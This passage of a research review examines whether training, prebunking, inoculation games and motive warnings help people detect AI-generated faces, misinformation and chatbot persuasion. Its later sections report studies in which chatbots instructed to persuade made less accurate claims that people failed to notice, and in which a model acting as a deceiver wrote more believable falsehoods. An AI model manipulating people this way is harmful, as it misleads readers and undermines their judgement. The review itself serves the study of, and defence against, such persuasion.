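The evidence that practice helps with text is weaker. In *Eroding the Truth-Default*, Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026) analysed 918 judgements of news texts, rated on a scale from human to machine. Ratings fell early in each session, which means that people increasingly attributed the texts to human authors. The researchers interpreted this as people learning to detect AI, but the fall doesn't show that they got better at telling AI text from human text.

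### Judging the whole face

In *AI Hyperrealism*, Miller and colleagues (2023) attribute the hyperrealism of AI faces to how generators learn. Average features are over-represented in the training photographs, and generators may exaggerate them further.

A team led by the Australian National University (ANU) used this explanation to design a different kind of training. In *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (2026), Dawel, George and colleagues had 45 people attend to general impressions of each face instead of looking for flaws. PetaPixel's *You're Trying to Spot AI-Generated Faces Wrong* (2026) lists the six qualities involved: distinctiveness, memorability, proportionality, symmetry, attractiveness and expressiveness. The trainers did not explain how to use these qualities to judge whether a face was AI-generated.

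All 45 people improved when tested on new faces. Their average accuracy nearly doubled, and the best scores were close to perfect. A separate control study, in which people took the test twice, ruled out practice as the explanation. An online version of the experiment gave similar results. Greater suspicion alone could not have produced the best scores. People's confidence matched their accuracy only after training.

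This is the best evidence against the weaker reading of premise 3, that people who find no cue without training cannot learn to find one. But ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026) illustrates the work with faces from StyleGAN3, which dates from 2021. According to PetaPixel, Dawel says the training has yet to be tested on faces from outside the StyleGAN family. The study's abstract mentions no delay between training and test.

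### Why a cue expires

StyleGAN is a generative adversarial network, which means its developers train two networks against each other, one to produce faces and the other to tell them from real photographs. Whenever the second network finds a consistent difference, training adjusts the first to reduce it. Further development is therefore likely to remove visible flaws.

Another reason lessons on flaws have had limited success, according to Dawel, is that fraudsters may avoid using images with an odd earring or a sixth finger.

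Research on passport fraud has tested whether training still helps when fakes lose their more obvious flaws. Criminals can blend two people's faces into a single photograph so that both can use the same document. Gray and colleagues describe one experiment in which the blended photographs still had blurred hair and jawlines, and training people to look for these flaws helped. In another, the researchers removed such flaws and taught people to look for subtler signs, such as smooth skin, but the training had no effect.

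An outdated cue can do harm, because someone who has learned that AI gets hands wrong may take a normal hand as evidence that a picture is real. *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (Gilbert, 2026) reports that many people still rely on outdated cues and have too much confidence in their judgement. Experts can fall behind too. Iowa Public Radio's *He's trained in spotting deepfakes* (2026) reports that Hany Farid no longer trusts his own eyes and that deepfakes now evade detection tools he created.

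Dawel and colleagues expect general impressions to remain useful cues for longer than faults in one part of the picture, because these impressions come from the way generators learn. This is plausible, but a deceiver could still choose an unusual face.

### General media-literacy tips

Media-literacy tips, such as checking who published a story, do not depend on flaws in AI output, because they address whether a story is true rather than whether AI wrote it. For example, a false claim does not become more consistent with other reports when AI writes better prose.

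Guess and colleagues (2020) ran the best-known trial, testing Facebook's tips for spotting false news in the United States and India. Americans who read the tips rated both false and mainstream headlines as less accurate, but the drop was larger for false ones, so the tips increased both suspicion and discernment. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* puts the improvement in US discernment at 26.5 per cent. The benefit was still measurable several weeks later in the US, but not in India. The tips had no effect in a mostly rural Indian sample where few people used social media.

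Suspicion of health news can do serious harm. *A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism* (2024) found that tips made US adults more sceptical of both accurate and inaccurate cancer news. *Softly empowering a prosocial expert in the family* (2024), a Hungarian trial with about 550 people, found a more selective effect. Four weeks after the intervention, participants rated false political news as less accurate than a control group did, but rated real political news no differently. The effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation. Tips can therefore help people tell false news from real news without making them more suspicious of real news, but they do not reliably do so.

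Later reviews give reason to expect only modest results from training. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (2025), a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports short-term benefits from teaching adolescents to assess health claims. But it describes a review of community programmes that found only seven suitable studies among 1,117 papers, and warns that studies showing no effect may have gone unpublished.

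The other reason is that most people can already do much of what the tips teach. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (2025) pooled results from 194,438 people in 40 countries. They rated true news as much more accurate than false news, with a gap of 1.12 standard deviations, and were slightly too sceptical overall. The review suggests motivating people to use this ability instead of teaching them to spot false news. However, researchers had asked the participants to judge accuracy, and fact-checkers had already identified the false stories. Both conditions probably make the task easier than it is in an ordinary news feed.

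### A field test at a hospital system

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) measured what more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health did with their email at work, whereas the studies above measured what people said in a test. Over eight months in 2023, the organisation sent employees about one simulated phishing email a month, drawn from ten different messages. It randomly assigned them to see one of four types of training page or, in the control group, an error message if they clicked on the link.

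Training reduced the average failure rate by only 2 per cent. The wording of the email mattered far more. Dull messages fooled 1 or 2 per cent of recipients, while the most effective fooled over 30 per cent. More than half of employees clicked at least one link during the trial. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before.

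Few employees absorbed the training. Only those who clicked a phishing link saw a training page, about a tenth of recipients in a typical campaign. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and employees completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who finished an interactive lesson were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later phishing link, but people who choose to finish such lessons may already be more careful.

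*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain et al., 2021) found even less benefit in a 15-month study of about 14,000 employees at another organisation. Half of the participants saw a training page if they clicked on a simulated phishing link. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more phishing emails, compared with 647 in the other half. Ho and colleagues also describe a smaller follow-up study by Lain's team, in which training worked no better than emails warning employees of the consequences of failing again. Most of the benefit of training may therefore come from the reminder that phishing exists.

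These trials show that a course can fail well before fakes become undetectable, because people do not study it or apply it at work. They do not confirm premise 3, because the phishing emails contained warning signs that a careful reader could have noticed. Even the small gain at UC San Diego Health may not reflect better discernment. The trial counted clicks on phishing links but not genuine emails that employees wrongly ignored, so trained staff may just have clicked on fewer links of all kinds.

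### When doubt spreads to real evidence

People normally assume that what others tell them is true. *A digital media literacy intervention for older adults improves resilience* (2022) describes experiments in which researchers made people suspicious of whoever was sending them messages. The participants became better at recognising false messages and worse at recognising true ones. Training that warns of fakes, or seeing a lot of AI-made material, could have the same effect.

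In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of exposure to AI-made videos with 100 people. One group first watched AI-made videos that were clearly labelled as such, the other watched human-made videos, and then both groups watched more human-made videos. Despite the clear labels, people who had seen the AI videos reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, and less confidence in their own judgement.

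All the videos in the second part were authentic, so any doubt about them was a mistake. But the participants could not know that, and after a run of AI videos they had good reason to expect more. With no fakes in the second part, the experiment also could not show whether the extra doubt would have helped them catch one.

This kind of doubt helps people who want to dismiss real evidence against them. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit the "liar's dividend". Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is AI-generated. Lessons that stress how realistic fakes have become may make that excuse more believable.

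*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested whether politicians gain support by falsely dismissing real scandals as misinformation, in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed when there was video. The experiments took place before realistic AI video was widely available, so video may no longer give the same protection.

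### How much suspicion is justified

If fakes become more common, any given item is more likely to be fake, and people who don't become more suspicious will make more mistakes than necessary. Voice-game players and Reddit users have become readier to call things fake, and this could be a sensible adjustment.

Signal detection theory shows how large the adjustment should be. Let p be the share of items that are fake, D the harm of doubting a real item and B the harm of believing a fake. The criterion that causes the least harm on average is:

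c = (1 / d′) × ln[ ((1 − p) / p) × (D / B) ]

A positive c means leaning towards "real". The table applies the formula to a listener with a d′ of 0.9, like the recent players of the voice game, and assumes that both kinds of mistake do equal harm.

| Share of clips that are fake | Best criterion (c) | Fakes caught | Real clips flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 30% | 0.9 | 31% | 8% |
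| 50% | 0 | 67% | 33% |

The players answered "fake" about as often as they should if half of all clips were fake, as in the bottom row. Someone who judged ordinary voice messages the same way would be far too suspicious, unless believing a fake did much more harm than doubting a real message. If it did nine times as much harm and 10 per cent of messages were fake, the best criterion would be 0, the same as in the bottom row.

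As d′ approaches zero, the formula gives ever more extreme criteria unless the expected harms of missing a fake and rejecting a real item are exactly equal. Someone who cannot tell fake from real should therefore give every item the same answer, which depends only on how common fakes are and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

Wrongly dismissing a picture can also do more harm than wrongly believing it. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, an AI-generated picture on social media showed severe damage to the Carlisle Bridge in Lancaster. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* reports that Network Rail, which runs Britain's railway infrastructure, stopped trains until it had inspected the bridge, delaying 32 services. Network Rail would have avoided the delays if it had dismissed the picture as a probable fake, but if it made a habit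 of doing so, it could eventually let a train onto a bridge that really was broken.

Doubt is excessive when it is stronger than the share of fakes and the possible harms justify, or when it persists despite good evidence. Once engineers had found the bridge intact, there was no good reason to keep doubting its condition. A politician's supporters might reasonably wonder whether a damaging recording is fake, but they should doubt it less if several witnesses confirm what was said, and they should be just as wary of a recording that damages an opponent.

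## Prebunking and inoculation

Prebunking prepares people for manipulation before they encounter it, whereas debunking corrects a false claim afterwards. Most prebunking draws on inoculation theory, which the psychologist William McGuire set out in 1961. McGuire studied widely shared beliefs that people rarely hear challenged. Someone who has never heard an argument against brushing their teeth has had no practice answering one, so the first clever argument may weaken their belief. McGuire's remedy was to expose people to weakened arguments so that they could resist stronger ones later, much as a vaccine uses a weakened virus to prepare the body for the real one.

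Psychological inoculation combines a threat with a weakened counter-argument. The threat is a warning that someone is likely to attack a person's belief, which motivates them to defend it. The weakened counter-argument is a mild version of the attack, presented with a refutation they can use later. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* describes an example from climate research, in which researchers told participants that some political actors try to mislead the public about climate change, and refuted a misleading argument before participants saw it in full. This partly protected participants against it.

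*Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024) counts an intervention as a true inoculation only if it includes a weakened example. By this definition, Facebook's tips for spotting false news are prebunking but not inoculation, and so are accuracy prompts, which get people to think about whether what they read is true. Some of the analyses below pool all of these methods, which is one reason the analyses are hard to compare.

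### Claims, sources and techniques

An inoculation can target a single false claim, but whoever writes it has to know that claim in advance. Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, used a misleading petition which suggests that scientists disagree about whether humans are warming the climate. People who read only the petition lowered their estimate of agreement among scientists from 84 to 80 per cent. People who first read an inoculation message raised theirs from 85 to 92 per cent.

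An inoculation against a source warns people about a speaker, for example by revealing that a company pays a supposedly independent expert. It covers anything that speaker might say, including claims nobody has predicted. But it does not protect people from an unfamiliar account, and a deceiver can easily open a new one.

Technique-based inoculation teaches people to recognise methods of manipulation, such as scapegoating, that recur in many false stories. Most recent research has concentrated on it because it does not require knowing what the next claim will be or who will make it. However, this generality may make it less effective in some ways. Lu, Hu and colleagues (2023) pooled 42 studies in *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* and found that inoculation against specific content raised belief in accurate information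 more than technique-based inoculation did.

Inoculation also varies in how it is delivered. In *Combining different inoculation types to increase student engagement and build resilience*, Trecek-King and Cook (2023) distinguish passive inoculation, in which students only receive the message, from active and experiential inoculation, which involve them more. The climate message was passive, and the best-known active inoculation is an online game.

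### The Bad News game

In *Bad News*, a free browser game from 2018, the player runs a fake news business and tries to win followers and credibility. The game shows imitation social media posts and offers choices about what to publish. It rewards the player for manipulating the audience and steers them back when they behave responsibly. Each of its six levels covers one technique:

- Impersonation means posing as a real person or organisation through a fake account.
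- Emotional language stirs up feelings such as fear or anger.
- Polarisation drives two groups further apart.
- Conspiracy theories blame events on a secret plot.
- Discrediting attacks an opponent's reputation instead of answering their criticism.
- Trolling provokes people to get attention and outrage.

More than a million people have played it, according to Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, in *Re-Examining the Bad News Game*.

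Early evaluations found that players rated false headlines as less reliable after playing *Bad News*. But these evaluations included few true headlines or ignored the ratings of those they did include, so players may simply have become more suspicious of all headlines. Four teams of undergraduates at the University of Victoria in Canada tested this possibility in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023). Their 353 participants rated 24 false and 8 true tweets, played either *Bad News* or *Tetris*, and rated the tweets again.

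All four teams found that *Bad News* lowered belief in the false tweets. It lowered belief in the true tweets almost as much, by 0.51 standard deviations compared with 0.58 for the false ones. Players became more inclined to answer "false" but no better at telling true tweets from false ones, as measured by the AUC.

### Ninety-second videos

A game takes time and attracts people who are already interested. For *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022), Roozenbeek, van der Linden and colleagues therefore worked with Jigsaw, a unit of Google, to make five videos of about 90 seconds each. The videos cover emotional language, incoherent arguments, false dichotomies (pretending there are only two options), scapegoating and personal attacks. Each one warns of manipulation, explains how to refute the technique and gives a harmless example, such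 as a clip from the cartoon *Family Guy*.

In six laboratory experiments with 6,464 Americans, participants watched one of these videos or an unrelated one about freezer burn. They then rated ten invented social media posts, some using the manipulation technique and some neutral. In the first five experiments, the videos improved recognition of the technique by 0.28 to 0.68 standard deviations. They improved how well people separated manipulative from neutral posts when rating trustworthiness by less, 0.10 to 0.32 standard deviations. Because these experiments included neutral posts, they could show whether the videos made people suspicious of all posts. However, the manipulative posts were not necessarily false, so the results do not establish that viewers became better at judging truth.

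The researchers then ran two of the videos as advertisements on YouTube, where about 967,000 people watched at least 30 seconds. Within 24 hours, YouTube showed 30 per cent of these viewers a single question about which technique, if any, a headline used. One headline presented better schools and action on street crime as the only two options. The viewers recognised the technique about 5 per cent more often than a comparison group that answered the same questions without having seen a video, based on 22,632 answers from the two groups.

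The effect was slightly smaller than the minimum the researchers had set in advance as worthwhile, though at about five US cents a view, a small gain could still be good value. A more serious problem is that every test headline contained a manipulation technique. Someone who has just watched a video about emotional language may be more likely to choose "emotional language" for any headline, which would have raised their score. The field test therefore has the same weakness as a course that tests people only on fakes.

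Selection could also have contributed to the result. Viewers could skip the advertisement, so those who watched for 30 seconds were probably more patient or more interested than average. The comparison group matched them on demographics but had not been selected in this way. Only about 4 per cent of the viewers who saw a question answered it.

Later videos suggest a limit to how short an inoculation can be. *Video inoculation against election misinformation across 12 EU nations* tested 50-second and 20-second versions of three videos. All three 50-second versions helped people tell manipulative posts from neutral ones. The 20-second versions still helped people name the manipulation technique, but mostly didn't help them tell the posts apart.

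### Analyses that disagree

Several research teams have asked whether inoculation improves discrimination once they separate it from response bias. They reach opposite conclusions.

| Analysis | Evidence | Discrimination | Response bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modirrousta-Galian and Higham | Five studies of two games | No gain | More "false" answers |
| Graham and colleagues | Four replications with *Bad News*, 353 people | No gain | More "false" answers |
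| Simchon and colleagues | 33 experiments with games and videos, 37,025 people | Gain | No change |
| Network meta-analysis | 30 experiments with several kinds of prebunking, 30,530 people | No gain | More "false" answers |
| Seabrooke and colleagues | One experiment with *Bad News*, 150 people | No gain | No overall change |

The favourable result comes from *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025), the reply from the games' defenders that Stafford discusses. It covers the largest number of people, but Stafford points out that all 33 experiments come from the research group that developed the interventions. If those experiments share a flaw, adding more of them does not remove it. For example, the false items might have unrealistically clear signs of manipulation. People could learn to spot those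 signs and gain little that would help them with ordinary news.

*The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, a network meta-analysis, reaches the opposite conclusion from a similar amount of data. This method compares several treatments at once, including some that no experiment has tested against each other. Inoculation and media-literacy training made people more reluctant to judge anything true, but no better at telling true from false. Paying people for correct answers did make them better at it, without making them more or less reluctant. This suggests that many participants could already tell true from false better than they usually bothered to.

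Players may answer "false" more often because they demand stronger evidence before they call a story true, or because every story has come to seem less plausible to them. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham warn that their measure of response bias cannot distinguish between these explanations. In either case, players become less likely to accept true stories as well as false ones.

Other reviews do little to settle whether inoculation improves discernment or only makes people more suspicious. Lu's team found that inoculation increased the gap between people's ratings of true and false information by 0.20 standard deviations. But that estimate comes from only 12 results in five articles, and Seabrooke and colleagues argue that a difference between average ratings still mixes discrimination with bias. *Effects of Prebunking Interventions on Misinformation* is larger, with 40 studies and 85,373 people,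 but it covers only responses to misleading content, so it cannot separate the two at all.

### Headlines, order and feedback

Seabrooke and colleagues list experiments on *Bad News* that help to explain the disagreement. The table shows some of them. Changes are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistically significant ones.

| Experiment | Test headlines | Change in discrimination | Shift towards "false" |
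|---|---|---|---|
| First evaluation, 2019, about 14,200 players | Same before and after | 0.17* | 0.40* |
| Online players, 2022, 1,216 people | Same before and after | 0.02 | 0.37* |
| Online players, 2022, 968 people | Set A | 0.13* | 0.19* |
| The same 968 people | Set B | 0.05 | −0.08 |
| Indian adults, 2023, 1,002 people | Different, in a fixed order | 0.45* | 0.15* |
| Online players, 2024, game alone | Same before and after | −0.05 | 0.35* |
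| Online players, 2024, game with feedback | Same before and after | 0.06* | 0.16* |

The choice of headlines probably explains the gain in the first evaluation. Its two true headlines had received wide coverage, and players rated them close to the top of the scale from the start. The researchers had written the false headlines themselves. A player who became suspicious of everything would still recognise the famous true stories and lose much trust only in the invented ones, which would look like better discrimination. The choice of headlines also mattered in the 2022 experiment with 968 people, where discrimination improved significantly on one set and not on the other.

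The largest gain comes from an experiment in India in which everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another set afterwards. An easier second set would have raised scores even if the game had taught nothing. The intelligence analysts' course had a similar problem with its two sets of images. The usual solution is counterbalancing, where half the participants get the sets in the opposite order.

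Seabrooke and colleagues repeated the Indian experiment with counterbalancing and preregistered it, meaning that they published their plan before collecting data. They used the original headlines and recruited 150 people of Indian nationality. The average AUC was 0.73 before the game and 0.72 after it. Answers shifted towards "false" among the 74 people who saw the headlines in the original order, but not among the 76 who saw them in reverse. So even the growing suspicion in the original experiment may have come from the headlines rather than the game.

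This experiment is good evidence against a gain as large as 0.45, but 150 people are too few to rule out a gain of about a tenth of a standard deviation. It also had no control group, and its headlines had aged since the first team used them. Each test contained only two true headlines and six false ones, so a person's AUC depended on 12 true-false pairings, and one unusual true headline could affect half of them. Most of the other *Bad News* experiments used similarly few headlines.

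Seabrooke and colleagues suggest three reasons why the game fails to improve discrimination. It concentrates on spotting false news and gives players little practice in recognising true news. Some of the techniques it covers also appear in reliable reporting; reputable newspapers, for example, can cover politics in a highly polarised way. It also teaches explicit rules, although people often judge headlines better than chance when they think they are guessing. Practice with examples and feedback might build on that intuition better than rules do. In Seabrooke's earlier work on AI-made faces, this kind of training produced large gains.

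Leder's team added feedback to the game. After playing, participants rated headlines and chose which technique, if any, each one used. They then learned whether the headline was real and whether their rating was right. In two randomised experiments with 191 and 321 people, those who received feedback were better a week later at identifying both true and false items than those who had only played.

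Players who received feedback also did better in four further experiments inside *Bad News* and a similar game, *Harmony Square*. Most of the benefit came from recognising real news, which the game alone does little to teach. However, Leder and colleagues could not randomly assign players in these four experiments, so they compared people who played at different times. The gains were also small. In the 2024 rows of the table, feedback halved the shift towards "false" but improved discrimination by only 0.06 standard deviations. The largest gain in the feedback experiments that Seabrooke's team lists was 0.19. The network meta-analysis found no significant effect of feedback on either discrimination or bias.

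### Spotting a technique and judging truth

Someone can learn to recognise emotional language without becoming any better at telling true news from false, because true stories can be emotional too. In *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024) tested this in five studies with 7,286 people. They based their headlines on actual news stories, some true and some false, and wrote versions with and without emotional manipulation. The emotional-language video helped people recognise the manipulation but did not help them tell true headlines from false ones.

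Adding an accuracy prompt to the video did improve this judgement, by raising belief in true headlines. One plausible explanation is that the video alone gives people a reason to reject emotional stories, while the prompt reminds them to judge whether a story is true.

This result may also reconcile some of the conflicting analyses. An inoculation can improve discrimination when the unreliable test items contain the technique it teaches and the reliable items do not. It helps much less when the technique is equally common in true and false items, as it was here. How well inoculation works outside the laboratory then depends on how strongly the technique is associated with falsehood in what people read.

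*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports a similar limit. An inoculation focused on accuracy made people about a tenth of a standard deviation better at judging false statements in favour of delaying climate action. It made no meaningful difference to how well they judged true statements in favour of delay, or statements supporting action.

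People also have to apply the lesson when no researcher prompts them. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025), in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, put the emotional-language video in the middle of a simulated feed. In four experiments, 3,832 people scrolled through 54 to 120 posts as they would on a real platform. The researchers recorded which posts they liked and shared and how long they looked at each one.

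The video reduced sharing of manipulative posts in only one experiment, by 0.16 standard deviations. The feed in that experiment contained only invented posts designed to test recognition of emotional manipulation. The effect on sharing disappeared when Wang and colleagues added invented posts that used other techniques, and it was also absent in two experiments with real tweets. The real-tweet results are weaker evidence of failure, since an emotional tweet can be honest, and viewers had no reason to stop sharing honest tweets. The result from the mixed feed is more worrying because that feed included the same type of post that people recognise easily when a researcher asks about it.

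### How quickly the effect fades

The YouTube test measured recognition after a median of about 18 hours. Maertens's team followed people for about a month in five experiments with 11,759 participants. For the climate message and *Bad News*, the effects in standard deviations were as follows:

| Inoculation | Immediately | After 8–9 days | After 29 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate message | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
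| *Bad News* | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant |

The emotional-language video could also remain effective for a month. Although playing seems more memorable than reading, the game's effect may have faded faster because *Bad News* players have to remember six techniques and apply them to new headlines, while the climate message deals with one claim. The figures for the game also come only from ratings of misleading content, so the decline may reflect a loss of suspicion as much as a loss of skill.

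People's memory of an inoculation predicted its lasting effect better than their motivation to resist misinformation did. This is a problem for McGuire's account, which attributes much of the effect to threat. Repeating the climate message after about eight days improved people's memory of it but not their motivation. After 29 days the effect was 0.48 in the group that had read it twice and 0.28 in the group that had read it once, but this difference was not statistically significant. A second session of *Bad News* did not produce a significant effect at 29 days.

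The network meta-analysis reports a different pattern, in which discrimination improved only after three or four weeks, when people also became stricter. This is hard to reconcile with fading memory. It may reflect which experiments followed people for that long.

### When AI writes the falsehood

Technique-based inoculation can give readers a usable cue even when they cannot recognise AI output. Readers still have to inspect the text, but they look at how it tries to persuade them, and they can notice scapegoating without knowing whether a person or a machine wrote the message.

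Inoculation would fail against a text that persuades without using the techniques people were taught to spot. For example, a calm message can make specific false claims without impersonating anyone, stirring up anger or mentioning a conspiracy. AI can rewrite a message in any tone with little effort, so a deceiver who knows what the videos teach can ask for a version that leaves those techniques out.

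Inoculation can also lead people to doubt true claims, because honest writers use many of the techniques it warns against. Suppose half of all claims are false, and 65 per cent of the false ones use emotional appeals. If 40 per cent of the true ones do too, an emotional appeal raises the chance that a claim is false from 50 to 62 per cent. If 65 per cent of the true ones do, an emotional appeal leaves that chance at 50 per cent.

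The most direct test with AI-written falsehoods is *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first used a language model to identify persuasion tactics in 214,646 fact-checked claims in 51 languages, and sorted the tactics into 13 groups. Appeals to authority and to emotion each appeared in about 65 per cent of claims. Fear, conspiracy theories and fabricated information tended to occur together. Fact-checkers chose which claims to review and rated most of them false or misleading, so these figures do not show how often accurate news uses the same tactics.

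The researchers then randomly assigned 749 American adults to one of five conditions. One group received no briefing, and another received an accuracy prompt. A third read only a reminder that persuasive wording does not make a claim false. A fourth learned about the 13 groups of tactics and practised on three claims with feedback. The fifth received the full briefing, which combined that lesson with the reminder.

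Everyone rated how believable they found 20 claims about recent events, from 1 to 7. Seven of the claims were true, and the older model GPT-4o had written the 13 false ones. The main measure was the gap between a person's average ratings of true and false claims.

| Full briefing compared with no briefing | Change in the gap |
|---|---|
| All claims | +0.23 (not significant) |
| Claims on unfamiliar topics | +0.42 (interval 0.03 to 0.80) |
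| Claims on familiar topics | +0.04 (interval −0.43 to 0.50) |

The full briefing thus produced no significant gain on average. In a secondary analysis, however, people would rank a true claim above a false one 76 per cent of the time without a briefing and 80 per cent with it. This difference was only just significant, and it was one of several secondary comparisons.

The 76 per cent shows that people could often tell these AI-written falsehoods from true claims even without help. They could still judge a claim by its plausibility, whether or not they could have recognised that a machine wrote it.

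The gain on unfamiliar claims is the most promising result, because fact-checkers have often not yet checked a new claim and readers know little about it. Guo, Ye and colleagues planned this comparison in advance, and the effect of the briefings clearly depended on familiarity. But participants reported their familiarity only after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. The interval for the gain also extends almost to zero. About 15 per cent of participants dropped out of the two conditions that taught the tactics, compared with 8 per cent in the other conditions, so those who stayed may have been more motivated.

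Belief in true claims was practically the same in all five conditions, at 5.08 to 5.09, while belief in false claims fell by 0.23 points under the full briefing. The briefing therefore did not cause the general suspicion that *Bad News* caused in several experiments. It is unclear whether the reminder prevented this, since people who learned the tactics without it did not become more cynical either.

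Participants rarely explained their ratings in the terms they had learned. Those who received the full briefing named a taught tactic in 4.1 per cent of their explanations for false claims, compared with 1.3 per cent for people with no briefing. Some may have used the lesson without mentioning it, but most judgements seem to have been based on something else. Participants gave all their ratings soon after the briefing, so the experiment does not show how long any benefit lasts.

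The same study includes separate experiments in which language models stood in for readers. When GPT-4o-mini answered as simulated American adults, its gap between true and false claims was 0.77 points with no briefing and 2.06 points with the full briefing, an increase more than five times the estimate for people. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, became worse at the task when it was given the tactics without the reminder, because its confidence in true claims fell. Human participants showed no such effect. These results are relevant to using models to screen content, but they are a poor guide to how a briefing would affect human readers.

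Guo, Ye and colleagues also tested what happens when a deceiver learns the tactics, again with simulated readers only. A model with this knowledge wrote more believable false claims, which scored up to 2.94 on the seven-point scale, compared with 2.68 without it. Giving the simulated readers the full briefing more than cancelled this increase.

But the deceiver in that test used the tactics that readers are taught to notice in the briefing. A more careful deceiver would avoid them, so inoculated readers would see no warning sign and might trust the text too much because it contains none of the tricks they learned to look for.

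## Warning people that an AI may be trying to persuade them

A motive warning is a notice only that a speaker or system may be trying to persuade people. Unlike inoculation against particular techniques, it does not depend on people spotting anything, so a deceiver cannot get around it just by avoiding familiar tricks.

The idea behind these warnings comes from the persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994 to explain how consumers cope with persuasion. People are less influenced by a speaker when they believe the speaker has a motive. For example, when a shop assistant says a coat suits a customer, she learns less about the coat if she remembers that the assistant earns commission, even though the words are the same. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) adds that a warning in advance can prompt people to think of counter-arguments, even if they notice no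 flaw in what the speaker says.

### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) measured how far chatbots can shift political opinions. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation. Most of them talked to one of 19 language models instructed to persuade them, and these conversations lasted about nine minutes on average.

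Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than half a point to its effect. A tenfold increase in the computing power used to train a model added about 1.6 points. Instructions mattered more, as models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Later rounds of training could matter even more, and one version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than an earlier version. Changes that made a model more persuasive usually also made it produce more checkable claims.

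Those extra claims were often less accurate. Fact-checking rated 81 per cent of all claims accurate. For the more persuasive version of GPT-4o, the share was 62 per cent when the researchers told it to use facts and 78 per cent under other instructions. False claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, since they had no additional effect once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. Telling one model to invent information did not make it more persuasive either, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

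People are bad at noticing when a persuader makes false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), chatbots moved people 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost unrelated to how strongly people felt that the persuader had "lied or made things up" (a correlation of 0.05). Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive. Participants rated the whole conversation, so they may still have doubted particular claims, but these results suggest that people probably can't filter out the false ones by inspection.

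Five to ten months later, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people the researchers could survey again.

### A warning before the conversation

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a warning about an AI's motives in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. In the first, people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, they discussed one of 15 political questions, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale.

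Before the conversation, some participants read a short general warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives beyond giving accurate information. They also read that models "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may present information selectively to favour one side. In the second experiment, another group read the same warning and also learned which side the AI would argue for.

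| Experiment | Warning | Effect on attitude change, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housing, GPT-4.1 | General | −1.8 | −2.9 to −0.7 |
| 15 political questions, Grok 4.5 | General | −3.2 | −6.5 to 0.0 |
| 15 political questions, Grok 4.5 | General, plus the AI's side | −3.5 | −6.9 to −0.1 |

Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings reduced attitude change by 48.1 per cent, with an interval from 36.8 to 59.5 per cent. Also telling people which side the AI was on did not reduce attitude change significantly further, although the intervals are wide enough that a modest further reduction is possible. General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which was not statistically significant.

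The estimate that warnings cut attitude change by half is less certain than its interval suggests. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings reduced attitude change by 2.1 points. People who saw no warning moved by 8.4 points on average, so this would be a cut of about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics differently, and the 8.4 is very imprecise, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3.

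The percentage may also understate how well the warnings worked. People who give an extreme answer tend to give a milder one when asked again, even if nobody has argued with them. Some of the movement the researchers measured was probably of this kind, which no warning could have prevented.

A British experiment supports the finding that warning people about an AI's motives works. For *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 adults discuss a policy with a chatbot instructed to promote it.

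| What participants learned beforehand | Average attitude change |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.6 points |
| That they would be talking to an AI | 13.1 points |
| The same, plus the chatbot's aim and instructions | 6.3 points |

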